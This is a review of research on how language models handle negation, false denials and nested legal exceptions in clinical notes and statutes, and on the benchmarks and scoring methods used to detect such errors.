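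A model could in principle notice that a statement in a note is false. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Two doctors added one invented recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers asked language models to identify any false medical content. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary in the magazine HealthManagement, the models accepted the invented advice in nearly half of the tests with a neutral prompt, but accepted false claims from social media much less often.

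Published accounts differ on the size of the study. HealthManagement gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and over a million prompts. All three report that models can accept false claims in realistic hospital notes.

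Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted under 25%. The largest current models may therefore do better than the overall figure suggests.

A model, like a human reader, would probably find a false but routine-looking denial harder to spot than advice to drink cold milk. The models in this test were also looking for errors, whereas a doctor who asks for a summary doesn't usually tell the model to check the notes for them.

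### The recommendation

The best evidence about the final link comes from 16 clinics in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a button that sent a patient's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis and treatment. Most users were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but not doctors. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024.

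The researchers found invented or inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4%) and classed eight of these as contradictions of the clinician's note. In their example, GPT-4o wrote that there were no signs of dehydration when the note did not mention hydration. This unsupported denial matters because a quarter of the patients were under five and a quarter had stomach or bowel complaints. Dehydration can kill a small child with diarrhoea, and its severity determines the treatment.

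Eight in 1,469 is about one in 184. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations during those three months, so the same rate would mean about 200 contradictions. This estimate is rough because the reviewers looked only at the tool's most detailed type of advice. The study does not report how many of the eight were false denials.

The reviewers separately judged that 115 responses contained harmful recommendations, mostly unsuitable medicines or a missing diagnosis. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of them and partly adopted 42, or 58% in total. The researchers calculated that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues found no patients injured by the harmful recommendations, and their counts don't link the eight contradictions to any of the 115. The study documents that decision support can invent a denial and that clinicians often follow bad advice, but not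 that a false denial has led to a wrong treatment.

GPT-4o also accepted mistakes that were already in the notes. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that many were matters of judgement and most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. A tool that sees only the note would probably accept a mistaken "denies black stools" too, and might then suggest ibuprofen for a sore knee.

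The record may still contain something that contradicts the denial. In one of the Kenyan consultations, a clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only a runny nose. GPT-4o flagged anaemia in her blood test and suggested a lack of iron, which the clinician added to the diagnosis. Slow bleeding from the stomach can cause the same kind of anaemia, so a blood test like hers could lead a doctor to ask again about black stools.

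## Large language models and missed legal exceptions, 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 tests, GPT-3 often applied a provision to a person it did not cover. By 2026, the leading models made almost no errors in applying rules that can be satisfied in several ways, and researchers had turned to exceptions, especially those that have their own exceptions. The evidence is thinner than in medicine. It comes from a handful of tests, some of which use invented rules, and the most detailed study of nested exceptions comes from a company that develops an alternative to language models.

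### Explaining a law without its exceptions

Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, tested how well four language models explain laws in simple terms. Each model explained 60 articles from Vietnam's Penal Code, Civil Code and Land Law twice, with a practical example, which produced 480 answers. Five law students sorted the errors into nine types, including "omission of exceptions".

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 | All four |
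|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with the wrong legal conclusion | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 | 110 |
| Misinterpreted legal term | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 | 98 |
| Omitted exception | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 85 |
| Omitted core element of the rule | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 | 80 |
| Five other types together | 63 | 69 | 39 | 50 | 221 |
| All errors | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 | 594 |

The models left out an exception about once in every six answers. Their total errors ranged from 89 to 196, but each missed between 19 and 23 exceptions. Le describes Grok-1 as the safest of the four. Nearly a quarter of its errors in the table were missed exceptions, which doesn't quite support Le's claim that its failures were almost entirely in the examples it made up.

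The students also rated each answer's legal accuracy from 1 to 5. Claude 3 Opus got the highest average, 4.71, although it made the most errors. According to Le, a model can earn a high score by handling the simple parts of an article well, even if it fails on the hardest part. A missed exception is easy to overlook when rating accuracy, since everything the answer does say may be true.

The one-in-six rate probably overstates the problem for ordinary laws, because Le picked articles that were known to be complex, some of them for their many exceptions. All four models are also several generations old. The prompt may have contributed to the omissions, since a simple explanation has to leave something out and the prompt didn't ask the models to keep the exceptions.

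Other studies of legal errors don't count missed exceptions separately. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) examined how five models, the newest being GPT-4o, worked through 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure. Its category "misinterpretation" includes misunderstood rules, incompletely applied rules, and ignored parts of the legal text. A missed exception could be any of these. Another category covers right answers that rest on false or incomplete reasoning. A model that ignores an exception still answers correctly when the exception doesn't change the outcome, so only questions where it does can reveal the error.

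### A rule with three levels of exceptions

*Confidently Wrong*, published in July 2026 by Paul Simpson, John Kozak and Lisa Doake, consists largely of such questions. All three work with Aethis, which develops the rule engine the paper recommends, so they have a commercial interest in showing that language models fail at this task. They have published their test cases, prompts and results.

Their invented statute on spacecraft crews has one more level than the version given earlier, which exempted people aged 60 or over from the flight-hours and licence requirement except on orbital missions. Veterans with 1,000 flight hours are always exempt, whatever their age and mission. The paper turns this pattern into a formula with four statements that are each true or false:

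- A: the person has at least 500 flight hours and a licence.
- B: the person is 60 or over.
- C: the mission is orbital.
- D: the person has at least 1,000 flight hours.

The person meets the requirement if A or D is true, or if the age exemption (B) applies and its exception (C) does not.

One test case is a 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 flight hours and no licence.

1. A is false, because the person has enough hours but no licence.
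2. B is false, because the person is a year too young. The part in brackets is therefore false for any mission.
3. D is true, because 1,000 hours is enough for the veterans' exemption.
4. One true part is enough, so the person meets the requirement.

The researchers gave each model facts about an applicant and the full text of the statute, including the exception, and asked whether the applicant was eligible. Each model answered every question three times. The table shows how often each model was right in March 2026 about four applicants, all of whom were eligible.

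| Applicant | Part of the formula that is true | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | D | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital mission | D | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Age 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital mission | D | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
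| Age 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital mission | A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The researchers think that most of the models treated the veterans' exemption as if it depended on age. That would explain the first three rows but not the last. The 60-year-old does not qualify for the age exemption because the mission is orbital, and misses the veterans' exemption by one hour, but has a licence and more than 500 hours and so needs no exemption. Claude Opus 4.6 may have stopped once it found that an exemption did not apply.

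### The March 2026 results

Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases. In all seven errors, it rejected an applicant who qualified. To test whether these errors were due to chance, the researchers asked the model each of the seven questions ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. A model with a 4.2% chance of answering correctly each time would give 70 wrong answers in a row only about 5% of the time, so the model's true chance of success on these questions was probably lower than 4.2%. Taking the majority answer from several attempts would not have helped.

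The same models did well on real immigration rules. British citizenship law requires applicants to show knowledge of life in the UK. They meet this requirement if they pass a test, are under 18 or at least 65, have a medical exemption, or an official exercises discretion in their favour. Every model tested on this rule got all 56 cases right. On 43 cases about the English-language requirement, which has more routes and conditions, the two Claude models and GPT-5.4 also made no mistakes. GPT-5-mini made one mistake, and GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model, got only 21 right.

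These two requirements offer alternative routes, any one of which is enough, and lack the long chains of "unless" in the spacecraft statute. The researchers conclude that the depth of those chains is the problem, not legal text in general. That is reasonable, but the citizenship rules may also have been easier because they are real and a model may have seen them in training, whereas the spacecraft statute is invented. The researchers say other parts of the citizenship rules contain chains as complex as those in the spacecraft statute, but they didn't test them.

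### A stronger prompt

As a simple remedy, the researchers wrote a second prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and watch for chains of exceptions. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it wrongly approved 20, up from none. Its score fell from 61 of 68 to 44.

The model's wrong approvals included applicants with 499 flight hours, applicants with expired medical certificates, and older applicants for orbital missions, where the statute withdraws the age exemption. The prompt appears to have led the model to give exemptions more weight without improving its ability to tell when they apply. GPT-5.4 made no errors with the plain prompt and one with the stronger prompt.

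This result comes from one alternative prompt. The researchers planned to test three others, including one with worked examples and one that asks the model to evaluate each route separately, but had not run them by July 2026. The evidence shows that a sensible-looking warning can make results worse, but other prompts might still work.

### Failures that vanished under the same model name

In April 2026 the researchers repeated their tests and found that most of the failures no longer occurred. They also retested a second set of invented rules, on insurance for building projects, to which they had added 16 cases.

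| Model | Spacecraft, March (68 cases) | Spacecraft, April (68 cases) | Insurance, March (58 cases) | Insurance, April (74 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 | – | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 | – | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | – | 56 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 68 | – | 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | 46 | 65 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had failed 70 times out of 70 in March, so the improvement in April is far too large to be chance. The model's name had not changed, and its maker, Anthropic, had announced no new version, but the researchers conclude that the model behind the name had changed. That is the most likely explanation, though a difference in the test software could also have contributed. The researchers used the same prompt but describe a separate script for the April runs, and they had already corrected two earlier results. Software that cut off some answers had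 made GPT-5.3 look much worse than it was, and they withdrew a claim about GPT-5.4 because no saved script could reproduce it.

The change supports both sides of the argument. For those who would let a language model apply the rules directly, it shows that the failure was not permanent. By April, two models had perfect scores on both sets of rules, and the paper acknowledges that its original insurance cases no longer distinguish the strongest models from its engine.

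For those who prefer a rule engine, the change in results shows that a test can go out of date without warning. An agency that tested Claude Opus 4.6 in March would have had an inaccurate report within weeks because the model had improved, and a later change could make it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made two more errors in April than in March, although a difference that small could be chance. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3 in the meantime, so nobody could repeat that model's test.

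An agency can limit this risk without a rule engine. It can run a fixed copy of an openly available model on its own computers. The model then changes only when the agency replaces it, but it keeps its errors. If the agency uses a company's model instead, it can repeat the test regularly. At the paper's price of about two cents a case, running all 225 original cases three times on GPT-5.4 would cost under $15. Repeating the test would reveal a change but would not undo the wrong decisions made since the previous test.

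### Harder insurance cases

Since the old cases had become too easy, the researchers wrote 20 harder ones on the insurance policy. Its chain has six steps.

1. The policy never pays to repair the defective part itself.
2. It does pay if the defect causes damage to other property.
3. It doesn't pay for property that workers damage only to reach the defect.
4. On projects worth at least £100 million, it does pay for that damage.
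5. Step 4 doesn't apply if the defect was in the design.
6. On projects worth at least £500 million, step 4 applies even to design defects.

Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 of the 20 cases right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got 19. GPT-5.4 had answered immediately at its default setting. It got all 20 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort to "low", which made it reason before each answer.

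All three models failed on the same case at their ordinary settings. Workers on a £200 million project damaged some property to reach a defect, and the damage was not a consequence of the defect. The expected answer is that the policy doesn't pay, because the claim fails at step 2. A reader who skips to step 4 would say that it does. The models approved the claim, so nested exceptions can cause wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals.

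The case is less certain than the spacecraft ones. Simpson, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases and their answers, and no insurance professional checked them. The text given to the models includes a comment on this gap in cover, which supports the expected answer. But when three models from two companies agree on a different answer, the wording may be unclear. The paper treats these disagreements as evidence of model errors, which assumes its own answer is right.

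### What a rule engine guarantees

In the Aethis engine, a language model reads the law once and writes its rules as code, with a reference to the clause behind each rule. Experts supply test cases, and the rules must give the right answers on those before anyone uses them. A *solver*, a program that evaluates logical formulas, then applies the rules to each applicant without a language model. Sergot and colleagues' 1986 program worked in much the same way, except that people wrote the rules by hand.

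The engine always gives the same answer for the same rules and facts. It checks each route separately, so a failed route can't keep it from finding one that succeeds. For the 59-year-old veteran, it evaluates the formula and returns D as true, however unusual the case looks.

According to the paper, the engine can't ensure that the language model found all the relevant law or translated it correctly. If a rule is wrong, the results are "incorrect but deterministic". Kowalski's mistranslated "unless" from the British Nationality Act would cause the same mistake in every case it applied to, while a language model that misreads the clause in some cases might get it right in others. But an expert can read a wrong rule and correct it for all later cases. The engine also needs its facts as structured entries, such as an age and a number of hours, which a person or program has to extract from documents.

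The engine's perfect score on the 225 cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the whole system works. The engine ran the same hand-prepared rules that defined the correct answers, so it could hardly get them wrong. The test also didn't measure how well a language model writes such rules. Writing the rules was the weak step in the tax tests by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, where GPT-5 did far better with statutes that people had translated into code than with its own translations.

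### The LegalBench check

The researchers also tested their system on nine LegalBench tasks, which other people wrote. This was a fairer test because a language model wrote the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted the facts of each case, and the engine applied the rule. The researchers compared the system with three models that answered the questions on their own.

Three of the tasks were chosen because their rules have several conditions that must be combined. One, for example, is to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The other six were drawn at random, and most of them only require the model to identify the type of clause or text.

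| Tasks | Cases | Engine | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen for their rules | 99 | 96 | 75 | 88 | 89 |
| Six drawn at random | 850 | 804 | 796 | 791 | 506 |
| All nine | 949 | 900 | 871 | 879 | 595 |

GPT-5.4's low score on the random tasks comes mainly from the prompt format. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to almost everything when given the standard LegalBench prompt, which includes a few solved examples. On one task about contract clauses, it said "yes" in 304 of 308 cases. When the researchers removed the examples, it got 143 of that task's 154 scored cases right, up from 83. The engine got 150. The table therefore greatly overstates the engine's lead over GPT-5.4.

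On the random tasks, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be chance. Its lead was larger on the three chosen tasks, but the researchers had seen those test cases while adjusting the system. The engine kept its lead on the two of these tasks where they tried a different model. With Claude Opus 4.7 extracting the facts, it got 86% of the hearsay cases right, compared with 83% for Opus alone. These results give some support to separating the facts from the rule when a rule has several conditions. They are weaker evidence about nested exceptions, because the tasks are only the nearest match the researchers could find.

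### Exceptions in real laws

In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied nested exceptions using 2,290 items from Chinese laws and policies, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies. They call it *silent scope omission* when a model applies a general rule and drops a nested exception without saying so.

The models had to turn each provision into a diagram of which clause limits which, rather than decide cases. If the spacecraft statute were in the collection, the diagram would have to show that the age exemption does not cover orbital missions, and that the ordinary requirement does not apply to anyone with an exemption. A missed exception would then be visible as a missing part of the diagram, even if it would not change the outcome for most people.

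In provisions that contain exceptions, Claude Opus 4.5 found 64% of the words that introduce the exceptions, GPT-5.2 found 57% and Gemini 3 Pro found 55%. The models also had to attach each clause to the right part of the rule, and the table gives their F1 scores for that step.

| Model | No exception | One level of exception | Two or more levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
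| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The scores are low even without exceptions, because the method requires the exact words of each clause in the exact position. Before discussing their differences, legally trained annotators agreed on the arrangement of exceptions only 66% of the time. A score of 0.22 therefore doesn't mean that a model would decide four cases in five wrongly. The drop in scores from left to right is more informative. Chen and colleagues found that it came from the nesting, not the length of the text. At two or more levels, the models often produced a plausible hierarchy of exceptions but linked it to the wrong words.

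Chen and colleagues had a language model draft the diagrams for their collection and legally trained people correct them. In a sample of 200 drafts, only 80 needed no change to their structure. For provisions with two or more levels of exceptions, a quarter of the drafts passed without changes. These results also matter for rule engines, since a model that writes an engine's rules faces nearly the same task.

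The language of the law also affected the result. The collection includes 500 Chinese provisions with official English translations. A model's diagrams of the two versions often had different structures, even when each looked reasonable by itself. In some translations, a condition that clearly belonged to an exception in Chinese became an independent condition in English. Someone who asks about the same law in both languages could therefore get different answers.

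Chen and colleagues then tested whether a diagram helps a model decide cases. On LegalBench cases where an exception affected the reasoning, adding a diagram raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 26% to 32% but lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 42% to 38%. The stronger prompt in *Confidently Wrong* also helped in some cases and did harm in others.

### Later models

The newest models tested on nested exceptions are from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Two studies from September 2026 test later models, but on different tasks.

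In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, what a professional should do in 107 difficult situations. In 24 of them, the answer depended on an exception to a professional rule. For example, doctors must normally tell patients the truth about their condition, but may withhold information that would cause the patient serious harm. The models missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant answers and wrongly applied one in 1.3%.

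These are low rates, but the situations were easier than a statute with several levels. Most depend on whether one exception applies, and only six of the 24 concern law. Three of the 12 models under test also judged the answers, without being told which model had written each one. Depending on the model, between 26% and 77% of the answers gave the correct professional rule as the reason. An answer based on general moral sense instead can be wrong about an exception that common sense would not suggest and that exists only because a legislature wrote it.

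Some exceptions also depend on how a rule treats missing information. The British Nationality Act's rule for abandoned babies doesn't count it against the child, while other rules treat anything not shown as false. *Not What You Meant* tested whether models can follow such readings when the prompt specifies them. Two of the leading commercial models got every answer right on the main set of questions. The best openly available model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading, and the weakest between 31% and 67%. Every open model also changed its answers to more than half of the questions when the researchers reordered the rules.

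The difference matters to a law firm or public office that runs an open model on its own computers, for example to keep files confidential. Drafters choose the order of clauses in a statute, and a model whose answer depends on that order can't apply the law reliably.

### Legal research tools, courts and chatbots

All of these studies used prepared questions. None tested a commercial legal research service or tracked whether a missed exception reached a client, an official or a court, so they can't show how often the error does harm. Aethis is trying its engine on real UK immigration cases, in which the engine prepares an evaluation and a solicitor makes the decision, but the results in *Confidently Wrong* come from test cases.

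According to Chen and colleagues, legal assistants increasingly search for relevant passages and pass only those to the model. If the search misses an exception, the model can't apply it, a problem that doesn't arise when the model has the whole statute. Even if the search finds the exception, the model may fail to apply it. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases. The risk is probably highest when an exception is far from its rule, as in many of the contracts that Koreeda and Manning studied.

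Training a model specially for law doesn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues tested three such models. ChatLaw found 1% of the exceptions, LawGPT found 7% and LegalOne-8B found 29%, all much less than the general models found.

Governments have also begun to offer the public legal information through chatbots, such as the "Virtual Legal Assistant" from Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, which Le mentions but did not test. The models in Le's study left out exceptions even though they were given the text of each article, so giving a chatbot the correct legal text would not by itself prevent this error.

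Research on legal mistakes by language models has paid more attention to invented material than to missed exceptions. Le describes an earlier classification by Dahl and colleagues that deals mainly with false facts and wrong citations. Invented citations are also easier to expose, because a judge or opposing lawyer who looks up the case will find that it doesn't exist. An answer that leaves out an exception can quote a real provision accurately, and the reader notices the mistake only by reading the rest of the law. Few missed exceptions are therefore likely to appear in court decisions or news reports, even if they are common.

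## How systems are tested for negation errors

False denials and missed exceptions are easy to overlook, so developers and buyers have to test for them deliberately. Several common ways of scoring AI-written text give nearly the same score when a "no" is missing.

### Why common scores miss a reversal

Researchers often grade a summary by comparing it with a reference text that a person wrote. ROUGE-1, a standard score for this, counts the words the two texts share, as *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (2020) explains. If the reference is "no evidence of pneumothorax" and a program writes "evidence of pneumothorax", the program's text contains three of the reference's four words but means the opposite.

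- Precision: all three of the program's words are in the reference, so 3/3 = 1.
- Recall: the program wrote three of the reference's four words, so 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.86

ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text, can reward a negation error and penalize a correct paraphrase. If the reference is "No pneumothorax was seen", the output "Pneumothorax was seen" wrongly reports a collapsed lung but has an F1 score of 0.86. "Pneumothorax is absent" is correct but scores 0.29 because it shares only one word with the reference. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes both faults. A missing "no" has even less effect on the score of a longer text. A 300-word note that matches its reference except for that one word scores 0.998.

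BERTScore estimates how similar two texts are in meaning by using BERT's embeddings to match each word with the most similar word in the other text. It shares BERT's weakness in handling negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that such scores fell after other changes to a sentence but stayed fairly high after negation.

Tests with messy input can also miss negation errors. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, misspelled words, replaced them with sound-alikes, or deleted them. Performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 settings. But Joshi deleted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, never "no" or "without". The study also graded answers to medical questions with ROUGE, a score that would hardly change if an answer lost its "no".

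### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* is two test inputs that differ only in a negation, an uncertainty cue or an exception, so that the right answers differ. A clinical pair for alert software takes five steps:

1. Choose a text and a question with a known answer. The report reads "CT shows no evidence of aortic dissection", and the question is whether to alert a doctor. The answer is no.
2. Change only the cue. Without "no", the answer is yes.
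3. Check that the new text reads naturally and that both versions can't be true of the same scan.
4. Give the system each version separately.
5. Give credit only if both answers are right.

Software that looks for the word "dissection" raises an alert whether a note reports a dissection or rules one out. It gets half the single answers right, but it gets both answers right in none of the pairs. Random guessing gets both right in a quarter of the pairs.

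A legal test can pair the non-disclosure clause that Koreeda and Manning quote, which bans disclosure to anyone "except its employees or partners", with a copy that omits the exception. When asked whether the recipient may show the information to an employee, a model should answer yes for the original and no for the copy. A model that relies on what such contracts usually allow will answer yes to both.

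Step 3 takes the most work. Yoon and colleagues first identified the part of each question that asks for the answer, because a "not" beside some other verb may leave the answer unchanged. They still discarded about 22,000 of their 126,756 pairs. Abrishamchian and colleagues used a language model to check that each reversed claim had the opposite meaning, read naturally and concerned the same things. In a separate check, they tested whether both claims could be true, and if so the model wrote a new reversal, up to three times. Two radiologists reviewed the output for *NAST* (2026), which pairs negated and affirmative questions about chest X-rays.

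Clinical notes are harder to edit because they often repeat facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to delete single facts from notes. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. The other 55 failed mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

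A useful set of pairs has to cover more than the word "no". The examples in this table are invented.

| What the pair tests | One version | Other version | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol as cue | "Effusion (–)" | "Effusion (+)" | Absent; present |
| Cue inside a word | "Unhelmeted cyclist" | "Helmeted cyclist" | No helmet; helmet |
| Distance from the cue | "No fever, cough, wheeze, chest pain or ankle swelling" | "No fever, cough, wheeze or chest pain, but ankle swelling" | Swelling absent; present |
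| Uncertainty | "Scan excludes pneumonia" | "Scan cannot exclude pneumonia" | Absent; possible |
| Unasked question | The doctor asks about fever and the patient says no | Nobody mentions fever | "No fever"; "not discussed" |
| Nested exception | Age 60, 600 flight hours, no licence, suborbital mission | The same person, orbital mission | Exempt; not exempt |

A test set also needs pairs in which the wording changes but the answer doesn't, such as "no effusion" and "effusion is absent". Otherwise a system could score perfectly by changing its answer after every edit.

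*MedFabric* (2026) changed one word in each of a set of medical claims and tested whether detectors noticed. Detectors caught changed numbers and directions, such as "higher" for "lower", more easily than swaps of "with" and "without". Both words fit the sentence equally well, so a detector has to check the source passage to tell which is right.

### Altered statements about clinical trials

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a contest in SemEval, a yearly series on language understanding. Each system read part of a breast cancer trial report and decided whether a statement followed from it or contradicted it. The organisers used ChatGPT, with human correction, to make 5,000 altered versions of the 500 test statements. In "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days", for example, "14 days" became "2 weeks" in one version and "3 hours"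 in another.

They reported two measures besides F1:

- *Faithfulness* covers alterations that change the right answer. Among the statements a system had originally judged correctly, it is the share for which the system changed its answer too.
- *Consistency* covers alterations that keep the meaning. It is the share for which the system's answer stayed the same, whether or not that answer was right.

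| Team and model | F1 on original statements | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM, Mixtral | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| CRCL, Mixtral | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| iML, SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

CRCL and iML had the same F1, but iML's system kept its old answer for 72% of the statements whose meaning had changed, which F1 alone would not have shown. GPT-4 usually changed its answer when the meaning changed, but it also did so after 22% of the rewordings that kept the meaning the same.

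These scores are only indirect evidence about negation. "Spans an entire year" contradicts "14 days" without any negative word, and the organisers did not report separate scores for statements with an added or removed "not".

The organisers' later test gave much worse results. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four kinds of clinical reasoning. The models averaged 25% accuracy, although they scored 92% on questions about the medical facts they needed. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't apply it reliably.

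The test had only ten examples of each kind, and some of its answers are open to dispute. If a trial has no comparison group, the answer key marks "the treatment was effective" as contradicting the results. But the paper defines a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true, and a treatment can work even if the trial doesn't prove it. "Neutral" would be a reasonable answer, but a model that gave it would be marked wrong.

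### Answer options that begin with "No"

*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose which finding was present in a chest X-ray. The options included the right answer (such as "Consolidation"), its denial ("No consolidation") and a different finding. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, got 31% of 235 questions right and chose the denial 153 times. GPT-4o got 63% right and chose the denial 25 times. Models did much better when the options contained no denials.

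The researchers then added a rule that changes an answer such as "No consolidation" to "Consolidation" when the question asks which finding is present. This raised MedGemma's accuracy to 97%, which shows that most of its errors were reversals. But in this test the denial is always the opposite of the right answer, so a program could find the right answer without looking at the X-ray. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule would help with a report in ordinary sentences, where there is no list of options to reveal the answer.

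### Planted flaws in contracts

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts, some of them from Koreeda and Manning's collection. The flaws are of five types: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terms, faulty structure and direct contradiction. Each type has one version that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, making ten categories. As an example of a costly omission, they cite a dispute over a contract that lacked a waiver of certain damages, in which one party had to pay $14.5 million, over twenty times its fee.

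Researchers asked four models whether a contract contained a flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 scores, about 0.64 on most categories in one of the two contract collections. It found over 90% of the flaws, but only about half of the contracts it flagged had one. The published figures imply that about half of the contracts tested were flawed, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 score of about 0.66.

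Omissions that broke a law were among the hardest flaws to find in Koreeda and Manning's contracts. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.32 on them, and Llama 3.3 had 0.09. A deleted "unless" clause would be this type of flaw, but the study doesn't report exceptions separately. No model identified the law that a flaw violated in more than 14% of cases.

Some of the test's methods weaken these results. Roy Choudhury and colleagues scored how well a model located a flaw with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, so a model that quoted the clause without its "not" would lose few points. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the flaws, a Gemini model decided which ones to keep, and a Gemini model helped grade the answers. Two of the four models tested were also Gemini models. One lawyer confirmed that the categories were realistic, and three language-processing specialists approved 98.6% of the flaws they reviewed. Their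 approval shows that most of the planted flaws are real, but not whether Gemini missed other kinds of flaws.

### When the checker and the answer key share a weakness

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, November 2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a small language model that compares a radiology report with an image classifier's scores for nine findings and flags any finding on which the two disagree. An earlier version of the test used reports with planted errors. A model that read only the report reached an F1 of 0.905 on it, so that version couldn't show whether a checker was using the image.

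The researchers replaced it with groups of four. Each group combines two real reports with two real sets of scores from other patients:

| Report | High score for atelectasis | Low score for atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| "No atelectasis" | Disagree | Agree |
| "Atelectasis is present" | Agree | Disagree |

A checker that ignores the "no" treats both reports alike and gets half the answers right. So does one that ignores the scores.

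On 131 groups of four answers, RAD-LINTER got 98.5% of the answers right, and a checker that used keywords and nearby negation cues got 80.5%. RAD-LINTER got all four answers right in 94.4% of the groups, compared with 56.5% for the keyword checker. The two were about equal on findings that had a high score but that the report denied or didn't mention, with 97.4% for RAD-LINTER and 98.2% for the keyword checker. The keyword checker did worse on uncertain wording and on findings that were present. The main test had only 17 answers that depended on uncertain wording and none about pneumothorax.

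The answer key came from neither radiologists nor the images. A separate set of hand-written rules in the tradition of NegEx and NegBio read each report and decided what it said. The same rules labelled the 1,816 examples on which the researchers trained RAD-LINTER. A misreading by the rules can therefore raise RAD-LINTER's score:

1. A report says "No change in the nodule". Suppose the rules take "no" to cover "nodule" and label it absent.
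2. The researchers pair the report with a low nodule score. The key says that the two agree, although the report describes a nodule.
3. RAD-LINTER has learned from the same rules, makes the same mistake and gets the point.
4. A checker that reads the sentence correctly flags a disagreement and loses the point.

A high score shows that the checker reads reports as the rules do, so it is evidence of correct reading only where the rules are right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no clinician validated the answer key and that their result doesn't prove that RAD-LINTER is better than the rules behind it.

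A second reader, a larger language model, helped select reports for the main test. It was instructed to follow the same conventions as the first, however, so it could repeat some of the same mistakes. The two readers agreed on all nine findings in only 54% of the reports that mentioned a present or possible finding. In a second test that didn't require agreement, RAD-LINTER's accuracy fell to 93.4% and the keyword checker's to 75.3%. RAD-LINTER's lead is therefore probably real, but its 98.5% accuracy in the main test is likely too high an estimate for ordinary reports.

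Answer keys written by people can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes by clinicians, from two public collections, with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A scribe that correctly recorded the bruise as possible would lose points when scored against that note. Over half of the discrepancies in one collection were missing facts, some of which were probably reasonable to omit from a short note.

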